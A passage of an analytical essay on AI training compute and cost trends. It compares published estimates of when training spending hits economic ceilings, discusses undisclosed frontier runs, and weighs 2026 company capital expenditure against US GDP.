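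Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million hours on H100 chips and cost $490 million. It got the same cost from the price of renting the chips as from their loss of value plus electricity. At that price per operation, a run that kept up with the 2018 trend would have cost about $16 trillion, roughly half of what the United States produces in a year. The estimate for Grok 4 is quite uncertain, because xAI's public statements are vague and Epoch AI had to assume how much larger the run was than Grok 3's. But even if Grok 4 used ten times as much compute as estimated, average growth since AlphaGo Zero would rise only from 2.8-fold to 3.8-fold a year.

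### Why tenfold growth stopped

So Carey's upper bound held, but it does not explain why growth slowed. Sevilla and colleagues collected estimates that put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at $35 million, AlphaStar at $12 million and GPT-3 at $4.6 million. These estimates are rough and come from different people, but taken at face value, they mean that prominent experiments became cheaper between 2017 and 2020. Growth slowed even though the most expensive of the three cost less than a five-hundredth of the $20 billion that Carey assumed a company could spend.

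Part of the slowdown comes from where one starts measuring. If AlphaGo Zero was a one-off experiment that DeepMind had special reasons to pay for, we should expect a pause after it even if nothing blocked further growth. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Epoch AI finds strong evidence of a slowdown even when it excludes the AlphaGo systems.

Epoch AI suggests that there was a "compute overhang" before 2018, meaning that experiments used little of the computing power already available. Once researchers saw that larger networks gave better results, they could scale up quickly by using more GPUs at a time. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed better chips and large purpose-built clusters, which took longer to get. Epoch AI is not confident in this account, but two things support it. Most of the growth that OpenAI measured came from using more chips at once, which existing hardware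 allows. The computing power used to train language models later followed the same pattern, growing more than ninefold a year until they caught up with the largest systems and about fivefold a year afterwards. The overhang does not explain why DeepMind went no further. Google evidently had the clusters, since AlphaGo Zero had already used 16 times the amount at which growth was supposed to become difficult.

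Money explains that better. Few people in 2018 had a product that would repay a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars. A commenter on Lyzhov's post asked what revenue anyone had earned to cover even GPT-3's cost, and argued that bigger models would need a purpose, either revenue or an experiment in which size mattered. Developers were careful even with much smaller sums. After training GPT-3, OpenAI found that a bug had left some test questions in the training data, but decided that retraining the model would cost too much. A company unwilling to spend a few million dollars on retraining was unlikely to multiply its largest budget by eight every year.

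Later spending also suggests that budgets were probably held down by doubt about the return rather than lack of funds, as Carey had thought possible. Grok 4 cost about 100 times as much as GPT-3, by the estimates above, and came only five years later. Google or Microsoft could have afforded $490 million in 2019. Growth did eventually resume, but at a slower rate.

The global chip shortage of 2020 to 2022 explains less of the slowdown than some have suggested. Lyzhov repeated the writer Gwern's suggestion that disruptions of supply and demand were one cause, in which case the slowdown might be temporary. Sevilla and colleagues also list the shortage among their hypotheses. But the slowdown began before the shortage, and by May 2020 the largest training run already used 250 times less compute than the trend predicted. GPUs in Germany and Austria sold for up to three times the recommended price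 in 2021, and tripling the price would account for only a factor of three of that gap.

Sevilla and colleagues also suspect that engineering difficulties slowed developers down. A very large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so specialized teams have to divide its layers among many chips and keep them all busy. Mistakes are also expensive, as OpenAI found with GPT-3. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has measured how much these difficulties mattered. Their effect is also hard to separate from that of the overhang, since learning to run large clusters is one reason growth beyond existing hardware takes time.

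Finally, companies may have trained larger models without disclosing them. This was unlikely in 2020, because a run large enough to stay on the trend would have cost over $1 billion at GPT-3's price per operation, and OpenAI's entire cloud credit from Microsoft was worth $500 million. Hidden runs are much more plausible in 2026.

### What is known about 2026

In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of that year's Claude models took fewer than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that had advanced the state of the art. Many took considerably less. This was the most informative figure a leading developer had published for some time. Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the same points on social media. He said that laboratories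 keep these numbers secret for competitive reasons and that publishing them had a downside for Anthropic too.

A limit of 10^26 is surprisingly low, only a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4, which was more than a year old by then. Epoch AI had estimated 1.5 × 10^26 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, though it called the figure speculative and thought anything between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 was possible. If compute had kept growing four- to fivefold a year since GPT-3, the largest run at the end of 2026 would be between 3 × 10^27 and 1 × 10^28, at least 25 times the limit that most Claude models stayed under.

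But Kaplan's statement covers only most of Anthropic's released models, while the trend tracks the largest training run by any developer. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes compute estimates on LessWrong, pointed out in a reply to backslashN that Anthropic's strongest released models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26. He considered a figure of about 3 × 10^26 for Fable. For a larger model that he expects Anthropic to begin training in January 2027, he guessed 1.5 × 10^27, down from the 6 × 10^27 he had expected for a leading model of that year. If he is right and no other developer has used more, growth since Grok 4 has been well below the earlier trend of four to five times a year.

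We also can't assume that other developers resemble Anthropic. McCandlish said that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors but has no access to their data. A less efficient developer may well have used more computing operations.

A company may also hold back from a very large training run even when it has the chips. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, published by the newsletter Transformer, Josh You of Epoch AI said that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs, at a time when OpenAI had around 500,000. The run would have occupied about half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months. He called this "pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI also needs its chips to serve users and run experiments. His argument weakens if companies' chip fleets grow faster than these other uses.

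### Why the largest run is hard to observe

Developers disclose less than they did in 2018, so a record training run can go unnoticed. In the second half of 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known run. Growth may have stalled, or a developer may have trained a larger model without disclosing how much computing power it used.

When a developer gives no details, Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from a model's test scores. For each test, it fits a curve relating scores to compute across models whose compute is known, then finds the compute that corresponds to the new model's score. On models with known compute, these estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model that took 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24. The method also overestimates compute when a developer finds a way to get better results from the same amount, because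 it attributes the improvement to extra compute. That could explain some of the overestimates that Kaplan complained of. Epoch AI does not use the method for reasoning models, which spend additional compute on each answer and are the models that matter most in 2026.

It has also become less clear what to count as a model's training compute. After the initial training on text, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and receives a score. Some probably also resume the initial training of an old model, as Nesov thinks OpenAI and Anthropic do. People might then count only the latest round of training, or all training since the model was first created.

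Operations are also no longer all alike, because chips can work with less precise numbers. They usually do about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Nesov originally guessed that some of Anthropic's Opus models took 3 × 10^26 operations at 8 bits, the work of about 50,000 H100s. After Kaplan's disclosure, he considered a quarter as many operations at 16 bits, which would take about 25,000 H100s, still half the original number.

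The most capable models may also remain unreleased. Another Chinese site, 机器之心, reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Kaplan's charts include three internal Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the last scored far above the best model Anthropic had released. Kaplan's statement about 10^26 does not cover any of the three. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic concedes that "the world can’t see what’s going on inside AI labs" and proposes that companies report how they divide their compute among different uses. If several did, outsiders could at least see how much goes into training.

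Large data centers are hard to hide, and Epoch AI tracks their construction through satellite images and building permits. Its *AI scaling* reports that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3 times a year. The largest site in December 2025 could have trained more than 20 models the size of GPT-4 in a month (Lee, 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). At that rate, it could have matched Grok 4's training compute in about five weeks and reached 10^27 FLOP in about ten. A developer with such a site could therefore have trained a model with twice Grok 4's compute by the spring of 2026. But satellite images cannot show whether the chips were used in those weeks for one large run, thousands of small experiments or answering users' questions.

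## Later estimates of the ceiling and why they differ

Several researchers have repeated Carey's exercise since 2018, and their dates range from June 2026 to 2047. All of them in effect use his formula, and if the ceiling is set at 1 percent of US GDP for every estimate, most of the dates fall between 2030 and 2033. The exceptions assume either that costs will keep growing as fast as they did before 2018 or that costs will grow much more slowly than they have since then.

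### The old trend, four years on

Lohn and Musser's report came out in January 2022 and still used OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months. Lohn and Musser priced computing at Google's public cloud rates, which came to about $450 per petaflop/s-day if the chips always ran at top speed. For their starting point they used the trend line, not an actual model. By the end of 2021, the line required a model of just over a million petaflop/s-days, which would have cost about $450 million. Their ceiling was the whole of US GDP, which at 3 percent growth a year would be about $26 trillion in mid-2026. Compute on the trend grows by 1.06 orders of magnitude a year, so with constant prices:

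log10($26 trillion ÷ $450 million) ÷ 1.06 ≈ 4.5 years

Lohn and Musser estimate that growth would reach its ceiling in June 2026 if computing prices stayed constant. They support that assumption with their finding that cloud prices had hardly moved since 2017. Nvidia's A100 chip of 2020 offered only 5 percent more operations per dollar than its predecessor at standard precision, although chips had become two to three times faster at training by using less precise numbers. As in Carey's calculation, cheaper computing would delay the ceiling by only months. The date would move to November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years, and to May 2027 if it doubled every two years.

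Lohn and Musser expected the trend to break within two to three years at the latest, before a single model would cost a year's GDP. They thought even $13.25 billion, the cost of finding the Higgs boson, was an improbable price for a training run, and the trend would have passed that figure in May 2023.

The 3.4-month doubling trend had already broken when Lohn and Musser wrote that it had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3. By their own figures, GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, while the trend predicted 20,000. Because the trend is so steep, that shortfall amounts to a delay of only eight months, which may be why they made little of it, though they did add that a slowdown might have begun. They also drew their trend line low. A line through AlphaGo Zero would have reached a million petaflop/s-days in May 2020, 19 months earlier than theirs.

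Lohn and Musser started their projection from the trend line instead of a real model, which moved their ceiling earlier by only a little over two years. At their prices, GPT-3 cost $1.65 million, about 1/270 of the cost of the hypothetical model they started from. If the trend had resumed from GPT-3's cost at the end of 2021, the cost of a training run would have exceeded US GDP in the fall of 2028 instead of June 2026.

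Lohn and Musser also estimated when the world would run out of chips. Nvidia was selling about 75 million graphics processors a year and earned 37 percent of its revenue from data centers. They assumed that the same share of its chips went to data centers and that Nvidia had 80 percent of the market, which gave a total of 35 million AI chips a year. If chips last three years, then by December 2025 the trend would require a single model to use every AI chip in every data center for three years. That is about six months before the cost of a model would exceed the whole of US GDP.

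Lohn and Musser counted far too many chips. As they acknowledged, data center chips cost more than gaming chips, so they make up a smaller share of units than of revenue. An H100 running at a third of its top 16-bit speed performs about as much computation as two of the chips they had in mind. The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 therefore amount to about 40 million of those chips, hardly more than they expected data centers to receive every year. With a tenth as many chips, the supply would have run out 11 months sooner, so the error makes their bound only slightly too generous.

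### Carey's method with a six-month doubling time

Later in 2022, Tamay Besiroglu, Lennart Heim and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI reran Carey's calculation with the six-month doubling time that Sevilla and colleagues had found. At that rate, compute grows by 0.60 orders of magnitude a year instead of 1.03. Their three scenarios differ in how fast computing gets cheaper and how much specialized hardware adds.

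| Hardware progress | Weight | Time for a tenfold fall in price | Years left | Years due to specialized hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 75% | 12 years | 8 | 0 |
| Moderate | 20% | 7 years | 12 | 3 |
| Fast | 5% | 4 years | 18 | 6 |

The scenarios look very different, but they all leave the same room for spending to grow. To see this, subtract the years due to specialized hardware and multiply the rest by the yearly growth in cost:

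Slow: 8 × (0.60 − 0.08) ≈ 4.2 orders of magnitude

Moderate: 9 × (0.60 − 0.14) ≈ 4.1

Fast: 12 × (0.60 − 0.25) ≈ 4.2

In each case, the cost of the largest run can rise roughly 15,000-fold. Carey had allowed the US government a 20,000-fold rise, from $10 million to $200 billion, so Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla kept roughly the same ceiling. On the corrected figures, with slow hardware progress, the government in Carey's estimate could keep up with rising costs for 4.5 years. In the later estimate, costs grow a little over half as fast, so it takes about eight years to reach the ceiling.

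They were also more cautious about specialized hardware. The three extra years in the moderate scenario correspond to a 24-fold gain in price-performance, and the six in the fast scenario to about a 130-fold gain, while Carey considered a thousandfold gain.

The weights are harder to justify. Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla applied them to three estimates of when compute growth would fall back toward the rate of Moore's law, and the weighted average is 9.3 years, or 2031. But Carey's dates were upper bounds, and treating them as the likely end of fast growth assumes that buyers will keep increasing their spending until they can't, when they had just stopped short of doing so. Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla warned that these were projections, not predictions. For the first few years, their projection was if anything too low. Its median for the largest model of 2025 was 8 × 10^25 FLOP, and training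 Grok 4 took about six times that.

### Working in dollars

Carey had to derive the growth in cost from the growth in compute. In Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), Ben Cottier instead estimated the dollar cost of training 124 systems. He divided each system's training compute by the number of operations a dollar bought at the time, assuming that chips ran at 35 percent of their top speed and that developers replaced them after two years. The most expensive system was Minerva, a Google language model of June 2022, at $3.27 million. His ceiling was 1 percent of US GDP in 2021, or $233 billion, which is 4.85 orders of magnitude higher.

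The time needed to cover that distance depended on which models he counted. Across all the systems, cost grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, or about threefold, which gives a date of 2032. Among the large-scale models alone, it grew by only 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or 1.6-fold, which gives 2047. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero again lower the estimated growth rate for the large models. Cottier pointed out that the gap in growth rates couldn't last, because ordinary systems would soon cost more than the large ones.

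His own best guess was 2040, with a 90 percent interval from 2033 to 2062. He assumed that the largest run would cost $380 million at the start of 2025 and that costs would then grow 1.6-fold a year. The starting cost was a good guess for one made two years ahead, since Grok 4 cost $490 million in July 2025. The growth rate, however, already reflects his judgment that developers will become less willing to spend. So 2040 is a forecast of when spending might reach 1 percent of GDP, not an upper bound on how long the faster trend could last.

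A year later, *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated costs more carefully for 41 models, each among the ten largest when it appeared. It found that costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90 percent interval 2.0 to 2.9). The paper set no ceiling, but projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Its projection started from GPT-4, at $40 million in March 2023. If the trend continued from there, costs would reach $233 billion after 9.9 years, in early 2033.

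Others extended similar trends much further. Heim warned in 2023 that the hardware cost of training one model could theoretically exceed US GDP around the mid-2030s (Meyer, 2024, *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*). He started from $9 million for Google's PaLM in 2022 (Scharre, 2024, *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*). Costs would have to grow a little over threefold a year to reach US GDP, about $25 trillion, in 13 years. That fits what Sevilla told Meyer, that compute was growing fourfold a year and each dollar was buying 1.3 times as much compute each year. At this rate, a run would reach 1 percent of GDP around 2031, four years before it reached 100 percent. Heim thought that for anyone to pay even 1 percent, "the capabilities need to be quite good".

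The economist Bertin Martens, of the think tank Bruegel, used a growth rate from Cottier and colleagues in *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth* (2024). He extrapolated to a cost of $60 billion for a single model in 2030 and nearly $6 trillion in 2035, which he found implausible. He estimated that the computing infrastructure behind such a model would cost up to $500 billion by 2030. Cottier and colleagues assumed that hardware loses value at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or about 28 percent, but Martens misread this as 140 percent and concluded that hardware becomes worthless in eight and a half months. His extrapolations don't depend on this mistake, but it makes owning AI chips look much more expensive than it is.

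Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, started from a training cost of $50 million for GPT-4 in 2022. He combined a seven-month doubling time for compute with price-performance that doubled every 2.1 years, so that costs doubled every 9.7 months. On that path, the largest run would cost $50 billion in 2030, $600 billion in 2033 and $8 trillion in 2036. Scharre thought large companies could probably spend tens of billions of dollars a year on training. Costs would reach that limit in the late 2020s. In another version, the doubling time grows by a month and a half every year, and the largest run doesn't cost $100 billion until 2041, about ten years later than on the first path. Scharre calls this adjustment arbitrary.

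### The estimates side by side

The last column of this table gives the year each estimate would reach Cottier's $233 billion. Carey's row uses the corrected arithmetic for a government without special hardware.

| Estimate | Yearly growth in cost | Yearly growth in price-performance | Starting cost | Ceiling | Date given | Year of a $233 billion run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carey | 6- to 9-fold | 1.2- to 1.8-fold | $10 million, 2018 | $200 billion | 2023 to early 2024 | 2023 to early 2024 |
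| Lohn and Musser | 8- to 11.5-fold | none to 1.4-fold | $450 million, end of 2021 | US GDP | June 2026 to May 2027 | 2024 |
| Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla | 2.3- to 3.3-fold | 1.2- to 1.8-fold | Not stated | About 15,000 times the starting cost | 2030, 2034 or 2040 | About the same |
| Cottier, all systems | 3.1-fold | 1.3-fold | $3.3 million, 2022 | $233 billion | 2032 | 2032 |
| Cottier, large-scale models | 1.6-fold | 1.3-fold | $3.3 million, 2022 | $233 billion | 2047 | 2047 |
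| Cottier, best guess | 1.6-fold | Not separate | $380 million, 2025 | $233 billion | 2040 | 2040 |
| Heim | About 3-fold | Not stated | $9 million, 2022 | US GDP | Mid-2030s | About 2031 |
| Cottier and colleagues | 2.4-fold | 1.4-fold | $40 million, 2023 | None | $1 billion by 2027 | 2033 |
| Martens | 2.4- to 2.6-fold | 1.3- to 1.4-fold | About $120 million, end of 2023 | None | $6 trillion in 2035 | About 2032 |
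| Scharre, constant growth | 2.4-fold | 1.4-fold | $50 million, 2022 | Tens of billions | Late 2020s | 2031 |

Heim put the ceiling in the mid-2030s and Scharre put it in the late 2020s because they used different limits. Heim asked when a training run would cost as much as the whole economy produces, while Scharre asked when one would become too expensive for a company. Their cost projections reach $233 billion at about the same time.

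The agreement around 2031 to 2033 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimates are not independent. Nearly all the later ones use Epoch AI's data on compute and chip prices, and several people worked on more than one of them. The ceilings also come from earlier work. Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla kept Carey's, while Cottier took his ceiling of 1 percent of GDP from a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who thought governments would stop at about that share. If Epoch AI's growth rate is wrong, most of the dates in the last column are wrong too.

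### A new estimate from Grok 4

Grok 4 is a better starting point than GPT-4 or PaLM because it is more recent and its training run was the largest known. Epoch AI puts the cost of that run at $490 million in July 2025. One percent of US GDP is now about $315 billion, or 640 times as much, so the cost of a run could grow by 2.8 orders of magnitude before reaching that level.

Epoch AI publishes two rates for the growth in cost. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives 3.5-fold a year, alongside fivefold growth in the compute of frontier language models since 2020. This is roughly consistent with its figure for chips, whose performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. For large-scale models of all kinds, Epoch AI gives 2.4-fold a year. The two rates lead to:

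log10($315 billion ÷ $0.49 billion) ÷ log10(3.5) ≈ 5.2 years

log10($315 billion ÷ $0.49 billion) ÷ log10(2.4) ≈ 7.4 years

Counted from July 2025, the ceiling is reached between the fall of 2030 and late 2032.

Comparing individual models doesn't settle which rate is better, because the result depends on the starting model. In Epoch AI's list of training costs, costs grew 2.9-fold a year from GPT-3, which cost $2 million, to Grok 4. They grew 2.4-fold a year to Grok 4 from OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2 that cost $4 million in 2019, and almost fivefold a year from PaLM, which cost $3 million in 2022.

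The estimate also assumes that costs kept rising after Grok 4. If nobody trained a more expensive model before the end of 2026, and growth resumes only then, the dates shift 17 months later, to between early 2032 and the spring of 2034. Kaplan's disclosure about Anthropic's models makes such a pause more plausible.

Carey's estimate left much more room for spending to grow, 4.3 orders of magnitude for a government, but his bound without special hardware was only 4.5 to 5.5 years because spending had to grow up to ninefold a year. If spending grew that fast from Grok 4's cost, it would reach the ceiling in three years.

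Slower growth would delay the ceiling by two years but allow a larger final training run, because the buyer would spend the same $315 billion on chips that had two more years to improve. If price-performance keeps growing 1.49-fold a year, that sum would buy about 2.5 × 10^30 FLOP in 2030 and about 6 × 10^30 in 2032.

Slower growth also makes the dollar amounts matter more. In Carey's calculation, a tenfold error in the ceiling or the starting cost moved the date by a little over a year. At the newer growth rates, the same error moves it by 1.8 to 2.6 years, so it is worth asking what the cost of a training run includes.

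### Renting, wearing out or buying the chips

Estimates of AlphaGo Zero's cost differ by a factor of nearly 60. They range from the $35 million price of the hardware and Carey's $10 million to $1.5 million for the final run in Cottier's 2023 study and $600,000 in Epoch AI's list. (The list also gives AlphaGo Zero about 250 times less compute than OpenAI estimated. That is hard to reconcile with the $600,000, since so little compute would have cost about $4,000 at GPT-3's price per operation.) Using the lowest cost instead of the highest would move the end date by about two years at Carey's growth rates, and by more than four and a half years at 2.4-fold annual growth.

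Much of this spread comes from different definitions, though some of it is disagreement about facts. Cottier and colleagues compared three ways of costing the same final training run. The purchase cost is the price of all the hardware. The amortized cost is the value the hardware loses during training, plus electricity. If chips lose 28 percent of their value in a year, they lose about 8 percent of their initial value during a three-month run. The cloud cost is the hourly rental price per chip multiplied by the number of chip-hours. It averages about twice the amortized cost because it includes the owner's profit.

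Amortized cost, cloud cost and purchase cost all grow 2.4- or 2.5-fold a year, so the choice among them hardly affects the divisor in the formula, but it greatly affects the starting cost. GPT-4's hardware cost $800 million to buy, 20 times the amortized cost of $40 million. Counting from GPT-4, purchase cost reaches $233 billion in the spring of 2029 and amortized cost in early 2033. Cloud cost reaches it in late 2031, if GPT-4's cloud cost was twice its amortized cost, as is usual.

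For Grok 4, rental prices and depreciation give the same cost and therefore the same date, but the purchase cost has to be estimated. If the run used Epoch AI's estimate of 246 million chip-hours over three months, it kept about 112,000 H100s busy. These would need about 190 megawatts at full load, including cooling and other equipment. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data center at $38 billion, or about $7 billion for 190 megawatts. This is rough, since the $38 billion describes a newer kind of data center and the three months are a guess. Applying GPT-4's 20-to-one ratio of purchase cost to amortized cost would give about $10 billion. With either figure, purchase cost reaches $315 billion in 2028 or 2029, about three years earlier than amortized cost does.

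The same confusion affects forecasts from inside the industry. Meyer recalls that in 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested there might be a $10 billion model by 2025. That figure was 20 times too high as an amortized cost but about right as the price of the hardware. Cottier and colleagues took a similar remark by Amodei, about a training run costing close to $1 billion in 2024, to mean amortized cost.

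Experiments also add to the cost. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model, including failed attempts and tests, takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final run. Carey's $10 million included earlier trials, while most of the later estimates cover only the final run. Including experiments at the top of that range, 4 times the final run, would move the new estimate 13 to 19 months earlier.

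A ceiling set as a share of one year's GDP limits what someone can pay in that year, so it is natural to compare it with purchase cost if the buyer needs new hardware for each record run. Amortized cost makes sense if the hardware is also used before and after the run. But a three-month run with an amortized cost of $315 billion would need hardware worth $4 trillion or more, about 13 percent of US GDP, and customers would have to pay for nearly all of it through other uses. The dates in the early 2030s therefore assume an AI business many times larger than the training run. Without one, spending would reach the ceiling in the late 2020s. The essay *Slowdown After 2028* reaches a similar date by considering what investors will fund. It predicts that funding can't sustain the present pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Otherwise, it expects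 that repeating this decade's growth would take until about 2050.

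## AI spending in 2026 and whether economic growth could lift the ceiling

Five American companies are together spending about 2.5 percent of US GDP on data centers, chips and other long-lived assets in 2026. This doesn't exceed Carey's ceiling of 1 percent, which was for a single experiment, but total spending can't rise forever as a share of GDP either. At recent rates it will reach 5 percent in 2027 or 2028 and 10 percent between 2028 and 2030. Once the share stops rising, computing power could keep growing at its present pace only if the economy roughly tripled every year, which none of the models of AI and economic growth comes close to predicting.

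### How much the companies spend

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) compares the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle with the US economy. Private fixed investment, in the last column, is everything businesses and households spend on buildings, equipment, software and similar assets.

| Year | Five companies' capital expenditure | Share of US GDP | Share of US private fixed investment |
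|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% | 4.3% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% | 7.1% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% | 13.7% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% | 19.2% |

Spending in the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5 percent of GDP. The five companies' spending was just below that share in 2025 and is far above it in 2026.

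These percentages are approximate because they compare the companies' worldwide spending with the GDP of the United States alone. They also include spending unrelated to AI. In 2022 and 2023, spending was flat at about $150 billion a year, and much of it paid for warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing. Subtracting all of the 2022 spending from the 2026 forecast leaves $600 billion, or 1.9 percent of GDP, which is still more than the telecommunications peak. But the table leaves out xAI and several smaller data center owners such as CoreWeave, which added about $38 billion in 2025.

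The apparent doubling of spending between 2025 and 2026 is probably exaggerated. Microsoft's 2025 figure covers the 12 months to June, while its 2026 figure is compiled from analysts' estimates and is 2.7 times as large. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a commentator's tally of company results, provides a cleaner comparison. It reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier.

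The same four companies have also raised their spending plans for 2026, from at least $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $740 billion in October. Adding Oracle's $65 billion brings the total to about $795 billion, or 2.5 percent of US GDP. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, counts SpaceX, which now includes xAI, instead of Oracle and gets a total of up to $828 billion. In May, Epoch AI expected AI capital expenditure by all companies to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026, which would be 3 percent of US GDP and almost 1 percent of world output.

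No company has published a spending figure for 2027. Wachter and Wachter based their estimate on contracts, leases and other commitments in company filings, and more recent statements support it. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that several banks, including Bank of America, forecast $1 trillion of AI-related spending.

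### One experiment and all computing

Amazon plans to spend $220 billion, which is 11 times the $20 billion maximum that Carey thought a company could spend. But that money would pay for all of Amazon's computing over several years, including running finished models and serving cloud customers. By comparison, training Grok 4 cost roughly 1/800 of what the five companies invested in 2025.

So the cost of a single run is still far below 1 percent of GDP. A run costing that much would require the $4 trillion or more of hardware estimated earlier, while the five companies together will have invested only $2.45 trillion for all purposes from 2024 to 2027. The limit on total spending therefore matters more than the limit on the cost of a single run.

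Nobody knows where that limit is. Carey could point to the Manhattan Project and Apollo, but there is no industry precedent for investing 5 or 10 percent of GDP in computers. Five percent of US GDP equals 29 percent of the country's current private fixed investment, and 10 percent equals 57 percent. It is hard to see how AI could absorb that much without taking money from housing, factories and everything else people build, or drawing heavily on savings from abroad.

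Spending starts at 2.5 percent of US GDP, so its share must double once to reach 5 percent and twice to reach 10 percent. How long this takes depends on how much faster spending grows than the economy. The next table gives the time from 2026, assuming that output grows by 3 percent a year. Since the companies can raise money worldwide, it also gives the time to reach 5 percent of world output, about three times as much money as 5 percent of US GDP.

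| Yearly growth in spending | Years to 5% of US GDP | Years to 10% of US GDP | Years to 5% of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84%, the four largest in the third quarter of 2026 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| 70%, Epoch AI's figure for recent years | 1.4 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| 44%, Wachter and Wachter's figures for 2027 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 5.3 |

Even under the most generous assumptions, that spending grows slowly and world output sets the ceiling, growth can continue for little more than five years. Some people in the industry expect spending to get most of the way to the ceiling. Wachter and Wachter quote Anthropic's Dario Amodei as forecasting that the industry will spend "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029". If that means $3 trillion in 2029, it would be nearly 9 percent of US GDP.

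### Compute growth at a fixed share of output

Carey allowed one exception to his bound, which was that AI might itself make the economy grow much faster. A larger economy can spend more on computing without giving up a larger part of its output. How much this helps follows from an identity like the one for training compute:

compute bought each year = output × share spent on AI × compute per dollar

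If AI spending stays at a fixed share of economic output, purchases of compute can grow only if the economy grows or each dollar buys more compute. With 3 percent economic growth and Epoch AI's two rates of chip progress, 1.30-fold and 1.49-fold a year, companies would buy 1.34 to 1.53 times as much compute each year as the year before, while new capacity has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year. Annual purchases would double every 20 to 28 months.

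| Yearly economic growth | Growth in compute bought, slower chip progress | Growth in compute bought, faster chip progress |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.3-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 10% | 1.4-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 30% | 1.7-fold | 1.9-fold |
| 100% | 2.6-fold | 3.0-fold |
| 200% | 3.9-fold | 4.5-fold |

Economists who write about AI often call growth of more than 30 percent a year "explosive", since it would be several times faster than the East Asian economies grew in their best years. If AI spending stayed a fixed share of output, even explosive growth would leave compute growing more slowly than it does now. For compute to keep quadrupling every year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, output would have to multiply by 2.7 to 3.1 every year. According to Epoch AI, if the leading developers one day use most of the world's AI chips, fourfold growth would require capital expenditure to more than double annually,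 starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

The table may be a little optimistic, because chips are only part of the total cost. About 35 percent of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went to data centers and 65 percent to servers and networking equipment, according to the company's statement in Fitzgerald. Compute per dollar of total spending grows as fast as compute per dollar of chips only if the building and power supply needed for each unit of compute also get steadily cheaper.

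The slowdown would take a few years to show up fully in installed capacity. Suppose companies have been buying 2.5 times as much compute each year as the year before, and that multiple suddenly drops to 1.4. If they retire no old chips, installed capacity still grows by 84 percent in the first year, 64 percent in the second and 55 percent in the third, because each year's purchases remain large compared with what the companies already own.

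### Inferring growth from investment

Wachter and Wachter infer whether AI will speed up the economy from how much companies invest in it, because this is hard to predict from the technology alone. If companies invest sensibly, the amount they invest indicates how productive they believe AI has become.

Their model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Each sector produces output Y from capital K, with a productivity of z:

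Y = z^(2/3) × K^(1/3)

A company adds capital until the last dollar just pays for itself. AI hardware lasts about four years, so it loses a quarter of its value each year. Wachter and Wachter assume investors also want a 15 percent return, so each dollar of AI capital has to earn 40 cents a year. With this production function, the best amount of capital is proportional to productivity, so companies that want 2.7 times as much capital must believe AI has become 2.7 times as productive.

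The 2.7 comes from the spending figures. In 2022 the five companies invested $155 billion. If this just replaced the quarter of their capital that wore out, they owned $620 billion worth. From 2024 to 2027 they will have invested $2,452 billion. When productivity jumps by a factor of m, they have to expand their capital from $620 billion to m times as much, and then replace a quarter of the larger amount in each of the next three years. Solving for m gives:

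m = (2,452 ÷ 620 + 0.75) ÷ 1.75 ≈ 2.7

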